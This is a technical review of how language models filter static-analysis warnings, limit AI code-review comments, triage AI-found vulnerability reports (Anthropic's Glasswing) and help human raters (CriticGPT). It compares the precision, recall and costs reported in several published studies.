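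The fact that decides whether a warning is real is often in another file. Some filters therefore use an agent, a model that can search the code and open files over several steps. Xiong and Zhang tried both approaches on 50 CodeQL warnings about recent C and C++ code, 22 of them false. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 recognized 8 of the 22 false warnings. As an agent, it recognized 21 but wrongly dismissed one of the 28 real faults. When every file the agent had opened was put into a single prompt, the model again recognized only 8, so the improvement evidently came from investigating step by step.

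### The Tencent study

Tencent's advertising division runs the company's own analyzer, BkCheck, on every code change. A developer checks each warning, which takes about 10 minutes, and a second person rechecks those the developer calls false. From these records, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* draws 433 warnings from September 2024 to June 2025:

| Kind of fault | False | Real |
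|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | 107 | 29 |
| Division by zero | 139 | 19 |
| Access outside an array | 82 | 57 |
| Total | 328 | 105 |

The researchers tried six methods, each with four models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. They asked every question three times and took the majority answer. Four of the methods differed only in the prompt. The other two, LLM4SA and LLM4PFA, combined the model with static analysis. LLM4SA gives the model the warning and hundreds of lines of related code at once. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLM4PFA, which extracts the conditions along the path to the fault and has the model reason through whether they can all be true together.

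| Method | False positives removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 24–40% | 76–94% |
| Prompt describing the kind of fault | 52–65% | 54–87% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| LLM4SA | 84–96% | 65–86% |
| LLM4PFA | 94–98% | 75–88% |

Each range spans the results for the four models. LLM4PFA was the best method, though its two top figures came from different models. With GPT-4o it removed 98% of the false positives and kept 75% of the real bugs. With Claude it removed 94% and kept 88%.

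Reviewers at Tencent spend about 20 minutes over two rounds on a false warning and about 10 on a real one, so going through all 433 warnings takes about 127 hours. Filtering with Claude would leave 112 warnings, which would take 22 hours to review, but 13 real bugs would be lost. The filter saves about 8 hours of work per lost bug, so it is worthwhile if catching a bug is worth less than that on average. Switching to GPT-4o would save another 6.5 hours but lose 13 more bugs. That saves only half an hour per additional lost bug, so GPT-4o is probably the worse choice despite its higher removal rate.

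The cost of running the models hardly affects this comparison. Among the methods with reported costs, each warning took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds to process and cost $0.0011 to $0.12. LLM4PFA with Claude was at the expensive end, but running it on all 433 warnings would cost only about $52. The researchers also report that the models' written explanations cut the time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3, even when the explanations contained errors, but they describe no experiment behind that figure.

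Tencent expects a recall of at least 90%, which no version of LLM4PFA reached, so the researchers propose that it replace only one of the two rounds of human review. They excluded warnings that reviewers couldn't resolve or that lacked context, and those may be the hardest to judge. Four of the nine researchers had helped develop LLM4PFA.

### Some kinds of fault are much harder to judge

Most of the methods did best on division by zero, where the patterns are simple, and worst on null pointers, where a false warning often depends on a complicated set of conditions. The warnings that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements.

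Xiong and Zhang found far larger differences between security faults. They used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a deliberate vulnerability. At least one of four analyzers flagged 98.3% of the sound programs, and the best agent cut that to 6.3%. But the same agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities (22%), and the losses varied enormously by type:

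| Vulnerability | Share of real cases dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookies | 50% |
| Untrusted data stored as trusted | 77% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

An agent can check whether a warning about SQL injection is correct by following the user's data through the code. To judge a warning about weak hashing, it has to know that the algorithm is no longer safe, and it may dismiss the warning as advice about good practice.

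The last four types account for about 289 of the 314 losses. If the filter had skipped those types, it would have dismissed only about 2% of the other vulnerabilities, but people would have seen up to 297 more false warnings. A team would need results from its own code before choosing which types to exempt, because the benchmark programs are artificial.

Results also vary between collections of warnings. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four hand-labelled sets, and the best F1 for spotting false positives ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the sets. Having models debate, or taking the most consistent of several answers, mostly didn't help. So Tencent's 94–98% may not carry over to other companies, or even to Tencent's other analyzers.

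### Letting a program analyzer decide

To confirm a bug, a person or a model needs to find only one way of running the program that triggers it. To dismiss a warning correctly, they have to rule out every way. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, argue that a model's explanation can't do that, however convincing it sounds. Their example is a real bug in an Android sound driver, simplified here:

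```c
int items[16];
long requested = input->value[0];
if (requested > 16) return -EINVAL;
int n = requested;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input->value[i];
```

An attacker can get past the check on the third line, which seems to keep the loop inside the array. `requested` is a 64-bit number that the attacker can make negative, and `n` has only 32 bits. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check, becomes 17 when the program stores it in `n`, and makes the loop write past the end of `items`. A manual review and an earlier language-model filter both missed this bug.

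Analyzing a whole Linux driver precisely is usually impractical. Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, therefore has a language model write a harness, a small program that sets up the objects the driver needs and calls the suspect code. The analyzer Frama-C/Eva then checks the harness for every possible input value. EVIDENT drops the warning only if Eva rules out the fault.

A bad harness could still hide a bug. If the harness restricted the first input to values between 0 and 16, a reasonable range in normal use, Eva would correctly find no overflow in the harness, but the real driver would still be vulnerable. EVIDENT therefore requires numeric inputs to cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the setup code hasn't narrowed that range, that the analysis reaches the suspect line, and that it hasn't skipped part of the reported path. When a check fails, the model can revise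 the harness. If that doesn't work, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter, and Codex, a general coding agent, both of which let the model decide. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

| Filter | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs dropped, of 40 | False-positive rate of the remaining warnings |
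|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 62% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 56% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 56% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 59% |

EVIDENT had the lowest accuracy of the four (71%, against 73–76.5%), because a needless check and a lost bug lower accuracy equally. Compared with BugLens, it left 25 more false alarms but kept 14 real bugs that BugLens dropped. At Tencent's 20 minutes per false alarm, each of those bugs took about 36 minutes of extra checking, which is worthwhile for a fault that could let an attacker into a phone. With three other models, EVIDENT removed between 78 and 98 false alarms and again dropped no real bug.

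The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 the harnesses and Eva's results and let it make the final decision. It dismissed four real bugs, and it removed 98 false alarms, which was fewer than Eva removed alone. In three of the four cases it made a mistake about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it dismissed an alarm that Eva had raised. In another variant, the model chose the input values and nothing checked the harness. This variant removed 116 false alarms but hid nine real bugs, eight of them because the model chose too narrow a range.

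EVIDENT may still lose some real bugs, even though it lost none of the 40 in this test. A filter that loses 7% of real bugs would have about a 5% chance of keeping all 40. All but one of the bugs came from the same detector, and Li and colleagues had debugged their checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, though with a different model. EVIDENT also takes about 10 minutes and costs about $0.50 per warning. It needs a fault that an analyzer can check for, so it would be of little use for deciding whether a hashing algorithm is too weak.

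### Models question alarms more than reassurances

Filters that combine a model with an analyzer often pass the analyzer's findings to the model as evidence. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when that evidence is wrong. They took pairs of C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix, gave models each function with notes from an analyzer, and asked whether the function was vulnerable. Some notes were true, some claimed that a missing check was there (a false assurance), and some claimed that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

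The model deepseek-chat recognized 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. With false alarms, the share of repaired functions that it correctly called safe rose from 67% to 79%, the opposite of the intended effect. In its answers, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms, typically after looking for the supposedly missing check and finding it. It disputed only 28% of the false assurances and tended to repeat them as fact. This difference may explain both results.

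Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis in advance and tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced the detection of vulnerable functions in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any model. In the two configurations tested with true notes, accuracy was only about 2 points higher with a full set of them than with none.

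When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Showing the model the refuted claims before it judged the function raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Instructions in the main prompt were less reliable. One that presented assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% at first, but only from 38% to 45% on other functions.

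These results suggest that when a filter gives its model an analyzer's claim that a value is bounded or a path is impossible, the model may accept the claim even if it is wrong. Filters are meant to reject false alarms, so they can also make the opposite mistake and reject true ones. In the separate check, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the analyzer's true concerns. These concerns were only that a function doesn't guarantee something, so rejecting one isn't the same as missing a bug, but the same kind of mistake makes a filter drop a real fault. The experiment used single functions and notes constructed by the researchers, so the rates in a working filter could be quite different.

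### Wrongly dropped warnings leave no trace

As Coverity found, users complain about false warnings but rarely about missing ones. To notice that a filter dropped a real fault, someone has to connect the trouble the fault eventually causes with a warning from months earlier. Clicks, fix rates and false-positive rates cover only the warnings that people saw. In the Android test, the warnings kept by EVIDENT and BugLens had nearly the same false-positive rate, although BugLens had dropped 14 of the 40 bugs.

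Suppose an analyzer gives 1,000 warnings a month, 100 of them real, and a team can choose between two filters with the same error rates as LLM4PFA with Claude and with GPT-4o:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 75% |
| False warnings removed | 94% | 98% |
| Shown | 88 real, 54 false | 75 real, 18 false |
| False-positive rate | 38% | 19% |
| Dropped | 12 real, 846 false | 25 real, 882 false |
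| Real share of dropped warnings | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Developers would probably prefer filter B, which meets Coverity's 20% target, but it loses twice as many real faults as filter A. Either filter may be far better than none. If the team has time to check only 142 warnings a month, picking them at random would turn up about 14 real faults, while using filter A would turn up 88.

### Auditing the dropped warnings

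The team can estimate its losses by having people judge a random sample of the dropped warnings. Lawyers do the same when software sorts documents for a court case, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) uses the term "elusion" for the share of relevant documents among those nobody reviewed. For warnings, the estimate of recall is

**real faults shown / (real faults shown + real share of the sample × warnings dropped)**.

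Suppose the team samples 100 of the 858 warnings that filter A dropped and finds one real fault. The team would then estimate that there are about 8.6 real faults among all the dropped warnings, for a recall of 88 / (88 + 8.6), or 91%. Filter A drops so many warnings that even a 1% share of real faults among them amounts to about a tenth of all the real faults.

One such sample takes about 17 hours to check and gives only a rough answer. Finding one real fault in 100 warnings is consistent with recall anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly 100%, and the sample has a 23% chance of containing no real faults. If the team did this for four months and found six real faults in 400 warnings, the range would narrow to roughly 76–95%. Grossman and Cormack (2021) make the same point about legal documents in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, where they write that even a sample of 2,400 may reveal a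 major failure but can't guarantee success.

They also insist that the people who judge the sample shouldn't know the earlier decision. A team could mix dropped warnings with ones the filter kept and hide the model's explanations. Tencent's second round of review doesn't meet this standard, because the second reviewer sees the first one's notes. Reviewers also miss faults, as they did in the sound driver, so an audit will tend to underestimate the losses. Losses also compound across steps. If filter A keeps 88% of real faults and developers recognize 90% of those they see, only 79% get through both steps.

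A small audit can be much more informative if it samples each kind of fault separately. In the OWASP test, the agent dismissed 109 real cases of weak hashing. That category had only 107 sound programs, so at least half of the weak-hashing dismissals were wrong. Checking ten of them at random would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

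## AI code reviewers: limiting how many comments developers see

A static-analysis filter can hide only warnings that an analyzer has reported, whereas an AI code reviewer writes its own comments on a proposed change and can nearly always produce another if asked. It has no fixed list of checkers to switch off. It may also comment on different things each time it reads the same code, similar to the changing results that annoyed Coverity's customers.

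Google, ByteDance, Uber, Atlassian and OpenAI have published accounts of how they limit the comments their AI code reviewers show developers. All five put precision ahead of recall. Where they asked developers for an opinion, about three-quarters or more of the answers were favourable, but developers acted on only 27–65% of the comments.

### From many candidates to a few comments

The systems differ in detail, but most go through stages like these:

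1. A model reads the change and generates candidate comments.
2. A second model, or a second prompt, scores or verifies each candidate.
3. The system merges comments that make the same point.
4. It drops categories of comment that developers rarely value.
5. It posts only what passes a threshold or fits under a cap.

The fourth stage partly recreates the missing list of checkers. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes how Uber's system labels each comment, for example as "readability:naming", and suppresses comments whose labels have a poor record. ByteDance had such a list from the start. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 219 review rules, and ByteDance can block a category of comment without retraining it.

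ByteDance's system removes duplicates by turning each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouping comments with similar numbers, and keeping one from each group at random. This gives developers less to read, but a developer who has made the same mistake in three places may learn of only one.

The companies limit the number of comments mainly with thresholds rather than a fixed maximum per change, but developers still see only a few. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.1 AI comments per change at Atlassian.

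### Where to put the threshold

Google's AutoCommenter is the earliest of the five, with a first trial in July 2022. It compared code with Google's written guidelines, and each comment linked to the guideline that the code seemed to break. The model gave each prediction a confidence score from 0 to 1. Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* that they started with a cutoff of 0.98 to protect developers' trust. They checked several hundred predictions by hand and found that about 80% of those below the cutoff were correct.

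The model scored comments about some guidelines higher than others, whether or not the comments were right, so a single cutoff let through many comments about a few guidelines and hardly any about the rest. The team gave each guideline its own cutoff. It also dropped comments on lines the author hadn't changed, which had made up 80% of all comments.

Even so, only 54% of the feedback from early users was favourable. Fifteen developers from other teams then judged about 370 of the comments, and the bad ones clustered around particular guidelines. Hiding comments based on 17 of these guidelines would have raised the favourable share to 66%, though that estimate is biased upward because the team chose the 17 using the same comments. After the team also hid comments based on five more guidelines and rewrote many of the explanations, the favourable share of live feedback reached 80%, the team's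 target for a wider release.

Uber sets thresholds even more finely, for each combination of assistant, programming language and category. It has separate assistants for bugs, coding conventions and security.

Atlassian trained a small language model to predict whether the code's author will change the line a comment is about. According to Atlassian, the model's only input is the comment's text, not the code. It can learn that developers ignore "Needs improvement" and act on specific requests, but it cannot check whether a specific request is right.

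Atlassian's AI code reviewer uses a separate model to check its comments for factual errors. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found that this check made little difference, but they measured its effect by how often the comments matched ones human reviewers had written, and only about 4% did. This is a poor test of whether the check works, because removing a fifth of the comments, all of them false, would have raised that share only to 5%.

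Like the models trained on old FindBugs warnings, Atlassian's filter did worse on unfamiliar code. When Atlassian extended the reviewer from a few code repositories to all of them, the share of comments followed by a change fell from about 40% to 33%. The share recovered after the team retrained the filter on 53,000 comments instead of 10,000.

### What precision costs in missed faults

OpenAI's rule for showing a comment is nearly the same as the break-even rule with a penalty for lost attention. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want comments that maximize

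**P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm**.

In the earlier notation, this is p × B − C − (1 − p) × D. They give no values for the terms and call their balance between precision and recall an "opinionated guess". They say they gave up some recall because people bypass a noisy reviewer, which then can't catch any problems.

By contrast, OpenAI designs the automated checks that grade code during model training to catch as many mistakes as possible. These checks may be oversensitive, presumably because no person has to read each warning. Trębacz and colleagues argue that one checker shouldn't both grade code in training and review code for developers.

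They also improved precision without hiding any comments, by letting GPT-5 search the whole repository and run code. This version caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the code change.

ByteDance published enough data to estimate what a filter costs. Its second model, ReviewFilter, answers yes or no to each candidate comment. On test cases about code defects, it raised precision from 54% to 69% and lowered recall from 44% to 34%. For every 100 real defects in the code, that works out roughly as follows:

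| | Real defects reported | False comments |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 44 | 37 |
| With the filter | 34 | 15 |

The filter spares developers 32 comments but loses 10 real defects. If each comment takes 5 minutes to check, the filter saves about 16 minutes per lost defect. By the simple break-even rule, it is worthwhile only if finding a defect is worth less than 16 minutes of a developer's time, which seems too low for many bugs. These figures are approximate, partly because a language model graded the answers.

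Sun and colleagues justify the filter by saying that developers who face many comments ignore all of them, and that early mistakes badly damage trust. Both claims may be true, but the paper gives no figures for either.

A version of ReviewFilter that wrote out its reasoning before deciding on each comment kept 82% of the good comments, compared with 69% for the chosen version. But its precision was lower (66% instead of 77%), and it took 31 seconds per comment instead of 1.7.

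Roy Choudhary and colleagues also say that engineers tune out a reviewer with many false positives, again without an experiment to support the claim. Atlassian may already have the data to test it, since it chose its threshold through A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups. But it hasn't reported whether a looser threshold made developers respond less often to the high-scoring comments.

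### Correct comments that developers didn't want

ByteDance surveyed 137 users of its AI code reviewer, and 102 were positive. Among the rest, 17 complained about comments that were correct but unnecessary, and 15 about comments that were wrong. In one case, the reviewer flagged the number 100 written directly into the code. ByteDance's Go standards discourage this, but the developer clicked "dislike" on the comment. Google's raters similarly doubted that comments about a missing full stop were useful.

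Some comments were very wrong. One ByteDance comment told the code's author to remove an underscore from a name that didn't contain one. At Atlassian, the usual problem was missing context. One developer complained that the reviewer had mistaken JavaScript for PHP, and another that it had suggested an operator the language doesn't accept.

Uber's developers gave poor ratings to comments about readability, style, minor changes to logging and small gains in speed, but at Atlassian, readability comments were among those that developers most often acted on. The two companies' developers may differ, but the companies also measured different things, since Uber used ratings while Atlassian looked at whether developers changed lines after a comment. A developer might find a suggestion to rename a variable irritating but accept it anyway because doing so takes only ten seconds.

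### Useful, changed and resolved

| Reviewer | Favourable opinions | Comments followed by action | Same for human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCommenter (Google) | 80% of comments with feedback | about 40% | not given |
| BitsAI-CR (ByteDance) | 74% of surveyed users | 26.7% (Go code only) | 35–46% |
| uReview (Uber) | 75% of rated comments | 65% | 51% |
| RovoDev (Atlassian) | not given | 38.7% | 44.5% |
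| Codex (OpenAI) | over 80% of reactions | 52.7% | not given |

The companies that built these tools supplied all the figures, and Atlassian and OpenAI also sell their tools. Readers can't rank the tools by this table, because each company counted something different.

"Useful" ratings reflect only the developers who chose to click. At Google, only about 10% of AutoCommenter's code review comments got any feedback, and about 80% of that feedback was favourable. Out of 100 comments, about 8 got a favourable click, 2 got an unfavourable one, and developers resolved about 40. The favourable rate can therefore be 80% even when nobody acts on 60 of every 100 comments. Tricorder's not-useful rate had the same limitation.

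ByteDance and Atlassian count a comment as successful if the author later changes a line it refers to, but authors also edit code during review for many other reasons. To check how much this matters, Google sampled 6,000 cases and found that 50% of AutoCommenter's comments no longer applied to the final code. Vijayvergiya and colleagues read 40 of the cases where the comment no longer applied and found that the author had fixed the problem in 80% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 40% figure, but because they read so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 33% to 45%.

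A company could get a better correction by withholding a random sample of comments and counting how often the lines they were about change anyway. This would serve the same purpose as FindBugs' noise detectors. If 10% of those lines changed without a comment (an invented figure), ByteDance's 26.7% would fall to about 19%.

Uber runs its reviewer five more times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if none of the runs produces a similar one. This works only if the model flags the same fault reliably. If it flags an unfixed fault in 30% of runs, it will miss the fault in all five about 17% of the time, and Uber will wrongly count the comment as addressed. Roy Choudhary and colleagues say that five runs virtually eliminate this problem.

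They also say that their reviewer performs significantly better than humans, at 65% against 51%. But the human figure comes from internal audits of whether the code's author thought the comment identified a bug and fixed it. Human reviewers also ask questions and discuss design, and a good question may not require a code change.

On many review sites, people can mark a thread as resolved after fixing the code, after explaining why no fix is needed, or just to clear the page, so a resolved thread doesn't always mean the code changed. Atlassian's "code resolution rate" is based on changed lines, not resolved threads.

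None of these measures reflects how much a comment matters. At ByteDance, developers changed the code after 32% of comments about spelling errors, 18% of those about resource leaks and 12% of those about SQL injection, a serious security flaw. The last figure is very uncertain because it probably represents 3 comments out of 26. Still, a filter that learns from changed lines will tend to favour comments about problems that are quick to fix.

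The rate can also go up while the tool becomes less helpful. Suppose a reviewer posts 1,000 comments and 200 of them lead to changes. If the team removes 400 comments, of which 40 led to changes, the rate rises from 20% to 26.7%, but the number of changes falls from 200 to 160. ByteDance's rate rose from around 20% to 26.7% after it began removing weak rules. The rate alone doesn't show whether the removal was right, though it may well have been, since it spared developers a lot of reading.

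OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on changes written by people, and after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. Perhaps the reviewer is worse at judging code from its own model, or perhaps people care less about code they didn't write.

Only Google reported a randomised trial of the reviewer as a whole. It gave AutoCommenter to about half of its developers and found no significant difference in how long reviews took, how much time people spent on them or how many rounds of comments they needed. Developers with AutoCommenter wrote code slightly faster.

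Atlassian reports a much bigger effect. Changes with AI comments took a median of 14.4 hours to complete, compared with 20.7 hours for changes without them. But Atlassian didn't assign the comments at random, so the changes that drew comments may have differed from the others in ways that affect speed. Completion times also fell after Atlassian introduced the tool widely, though other things could have changed during the 77-week study period. The tools differ too, since AutoCommenter dealt only with coding guidelines.

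Uber has since started to combine several signals: the tone of developers' replies, whether developers addressed the comment, and what AI agents did after reading it (Bond and Ketkar, 2026, *Building uReview*). Bond and Ketkar add that accuracy matters more when the reader is an agent.

### When there are more reports than people can fix

A company can hide a comment about a variable name at little risk. It is much harder to justify hiding a security hole because the list is already long. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faces this problem in Project Glasswing, which has used AI to look for security holes in widely used software since April 2026. For open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteer maintainers, Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals:

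| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a less favorable count by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers.

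Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the two counts of repairs differ because the 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows of, while the 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Closed records miss many repairs, as they did with the bug reports from Google's FindBugs fixit. Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws, not 4%. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement for its own products.

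Even by the higher count, the backlog is growing. An email by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, lists 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Between then and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3, so the number of unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to 4,500. At that rate of patching, clearing the list would take nearly four years even with no new reports.

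That estimate is probably too pessimistic. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after early September, which left many maintainers little time to respond. Some of the unpatched reports must also be wrong or unimportant.

The number of wrong findings is hard to estimate because the outside firms reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They confirmed 94.2% of those, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that rate to include duplicates and real flaws that maintainers won't fix. Many of these would be effective false positives in Google's sense.

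Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside firm's review, partly because some maintainers asked for everything. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the bottleneck is Anthropic's capacity to validate findings. Sending unchecked reports eases that bottleneck by moving the work of checking, C in the break-even rule, from Anthropic to the maintainers.

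The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 of the reports they received from Anthropic. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and not yet assessed the other 9. So 76% of the assessed reports were false as security reports, although some may have described ordinary bugs. Results from one project aren't enough to show that the 94.2% figure is wrong, and serious faults may be unusually rare in curl's code, which would raise the share of false reports.

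Ranking matters even when every report is correct. If a maintainer has 10 hours a month and needs 2 hours to check and fix each flaw, they can fix 5 a month. If 40 correct reports arrive and 4 are serious, a maintainer who picks at random will fix a serious one about every two months, while one who starts with the serious ones will fix all 4 in the first month. Better precision can't help here because there are no false reports to remove. Working on one report can keep the maintainer from making a more valuable repair, which the break-even rule leaves out because it considers each warning separately.

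Claude's severity labels don't help much with this choice, because Claude rates so many flaws as severe that a maintainer can hardly use the labels to decide where to start. Cornelißen mentions an analysis, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high and maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The average benefit of a repair is also uncertain. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, which is the purpose of reporting them privately.

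Both senders and recipients of vulnerability reports have begun to limit them. Since 26 October 2026, according to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Anthropic paces its contact with maintainers according to the severity of the findings and how many reports the maintainers already have. Pacing delays reports instead of discarding them, but a flaw stays exploitable while its report waits. VulnCheck warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that somebody else, possibly an attacker, will find the same flaw.

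## AI critiques for human raters: experiments and what carries over

Raters have to give a verdict on every answer, however good or bad the critique beside it, whereas an open-source maintainer with too many reports can leave some unread. In two OpenAI experiments, critiques helped people notice more flaws, but neither experiment showed that the resulting ratings were more accurate. In later studies of other kinds of AI help, raters who had the help often did worse than unaided raters on the cases the AI got wrong.

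### Flaws hidden in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2022, when models were far weaker than they are now. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained a model to criticize summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the others, some honestly and some with a flaw they had deliberately hidden. Raters listed every fault they could find and then scored each summary from 1 to 7.

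Raters did half of their tasks without help. In the other half, they saw up to eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed and the ones the model rated most helpful listed first. The experiment therefore combined ranking with a cap on the number of critiques. Raters could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

The first three rows below are about the summaries with a hidden flaw, and the last two are about the model's summaries.

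| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Summaries with at least one listed fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average score | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Raters found more faults and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra faults were minor, but some were serious. The share of faults that were valid hardly changed, but because the lists were longer, the number of invalid faults per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

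The lower scores are harder to interpret. They may be more accurate, or the critiques may have made raters harsher. To find out, Saunders and colleagues would have needed summaries known to be flawless, and they had none. They first asked raters to compare answers, which is closer to how companies collect training data, but found that task harder to work with.

### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

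In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data first inserted a subtle bug into the code and wrote a description of it. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.

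The contractors then scored critiques of the altered code, rating separately whether each one caught the planted bug, missed a serious problem, contained a nitpick or contained a "fake problem". Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for. The researchers used the scores to train a reward model, which predicts how highly contractors will rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

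Contractors working alone caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with ChatGPT's own bugs instead of planted ones, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, CriticGPT's critiques contained nitpicks and nonexistent problems much more often than human critiques did.

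One critique contained both a good comment and a poor one. A user had asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's answer worked roughly like this:

```python
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
return open(path, "r")
```

CriticGPT correctly flagged the first line as insecure. The line compares only the beginning of the path, so a file in `/safedir-old` would get through. CriticGPT also flagged the last line for opening the file only for reading, although the user had not asked to write to it. A rater who trusted both comments would mark the answer down for a problem that doesn't exist as well as for the security hole.

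### How CriticGPT's search sets the number of comments

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more comments caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. They therefore added a search that lets OpenAI adjust this balance without retraining the model:

1. The model has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, even if it would otherwise have stopped. It writes four versions.
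2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The model extends each of these with another compulsory quotation and comment, again in four versions, which gives eight new candidates.
4. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates.
5. The search picks the candidate with the highest value of **reward-model score + λ × number of comments**.

The number λ is a bonus for each extra comment. These invented scores show its effect:

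| Candidate | Reward-model score | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.3 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 comments | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 comments | 0.6 | 1.0 | **1.8** | 2.6 |
| 5 comments | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | **2.7** |

An extra comment is worth including if it lowers the reward-model score by less than λ, so λ works much like a threshold. The threshold is loose because the reward model scores the critique as a whole. A comment about a serious bug can raise the score enough that a critique is selected even if it also contains a nitpick.

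The OpenAI researchers tried four values of λ, which gave an average of two, three, four or five comments, and used the setting that averaged four for most of their results. They don't know which setting would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a separate model for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

### Contractors and critic together

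In another condition, contractors started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their critiques covered about as many of the serious problems as CriticGPT's, and more than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors. No value of λ gave CriticGPT alone as good a balance between covering serious problems and avoiding nitpicks and invented ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering out the model's false comments.

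McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of this data wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% of them that poorly.

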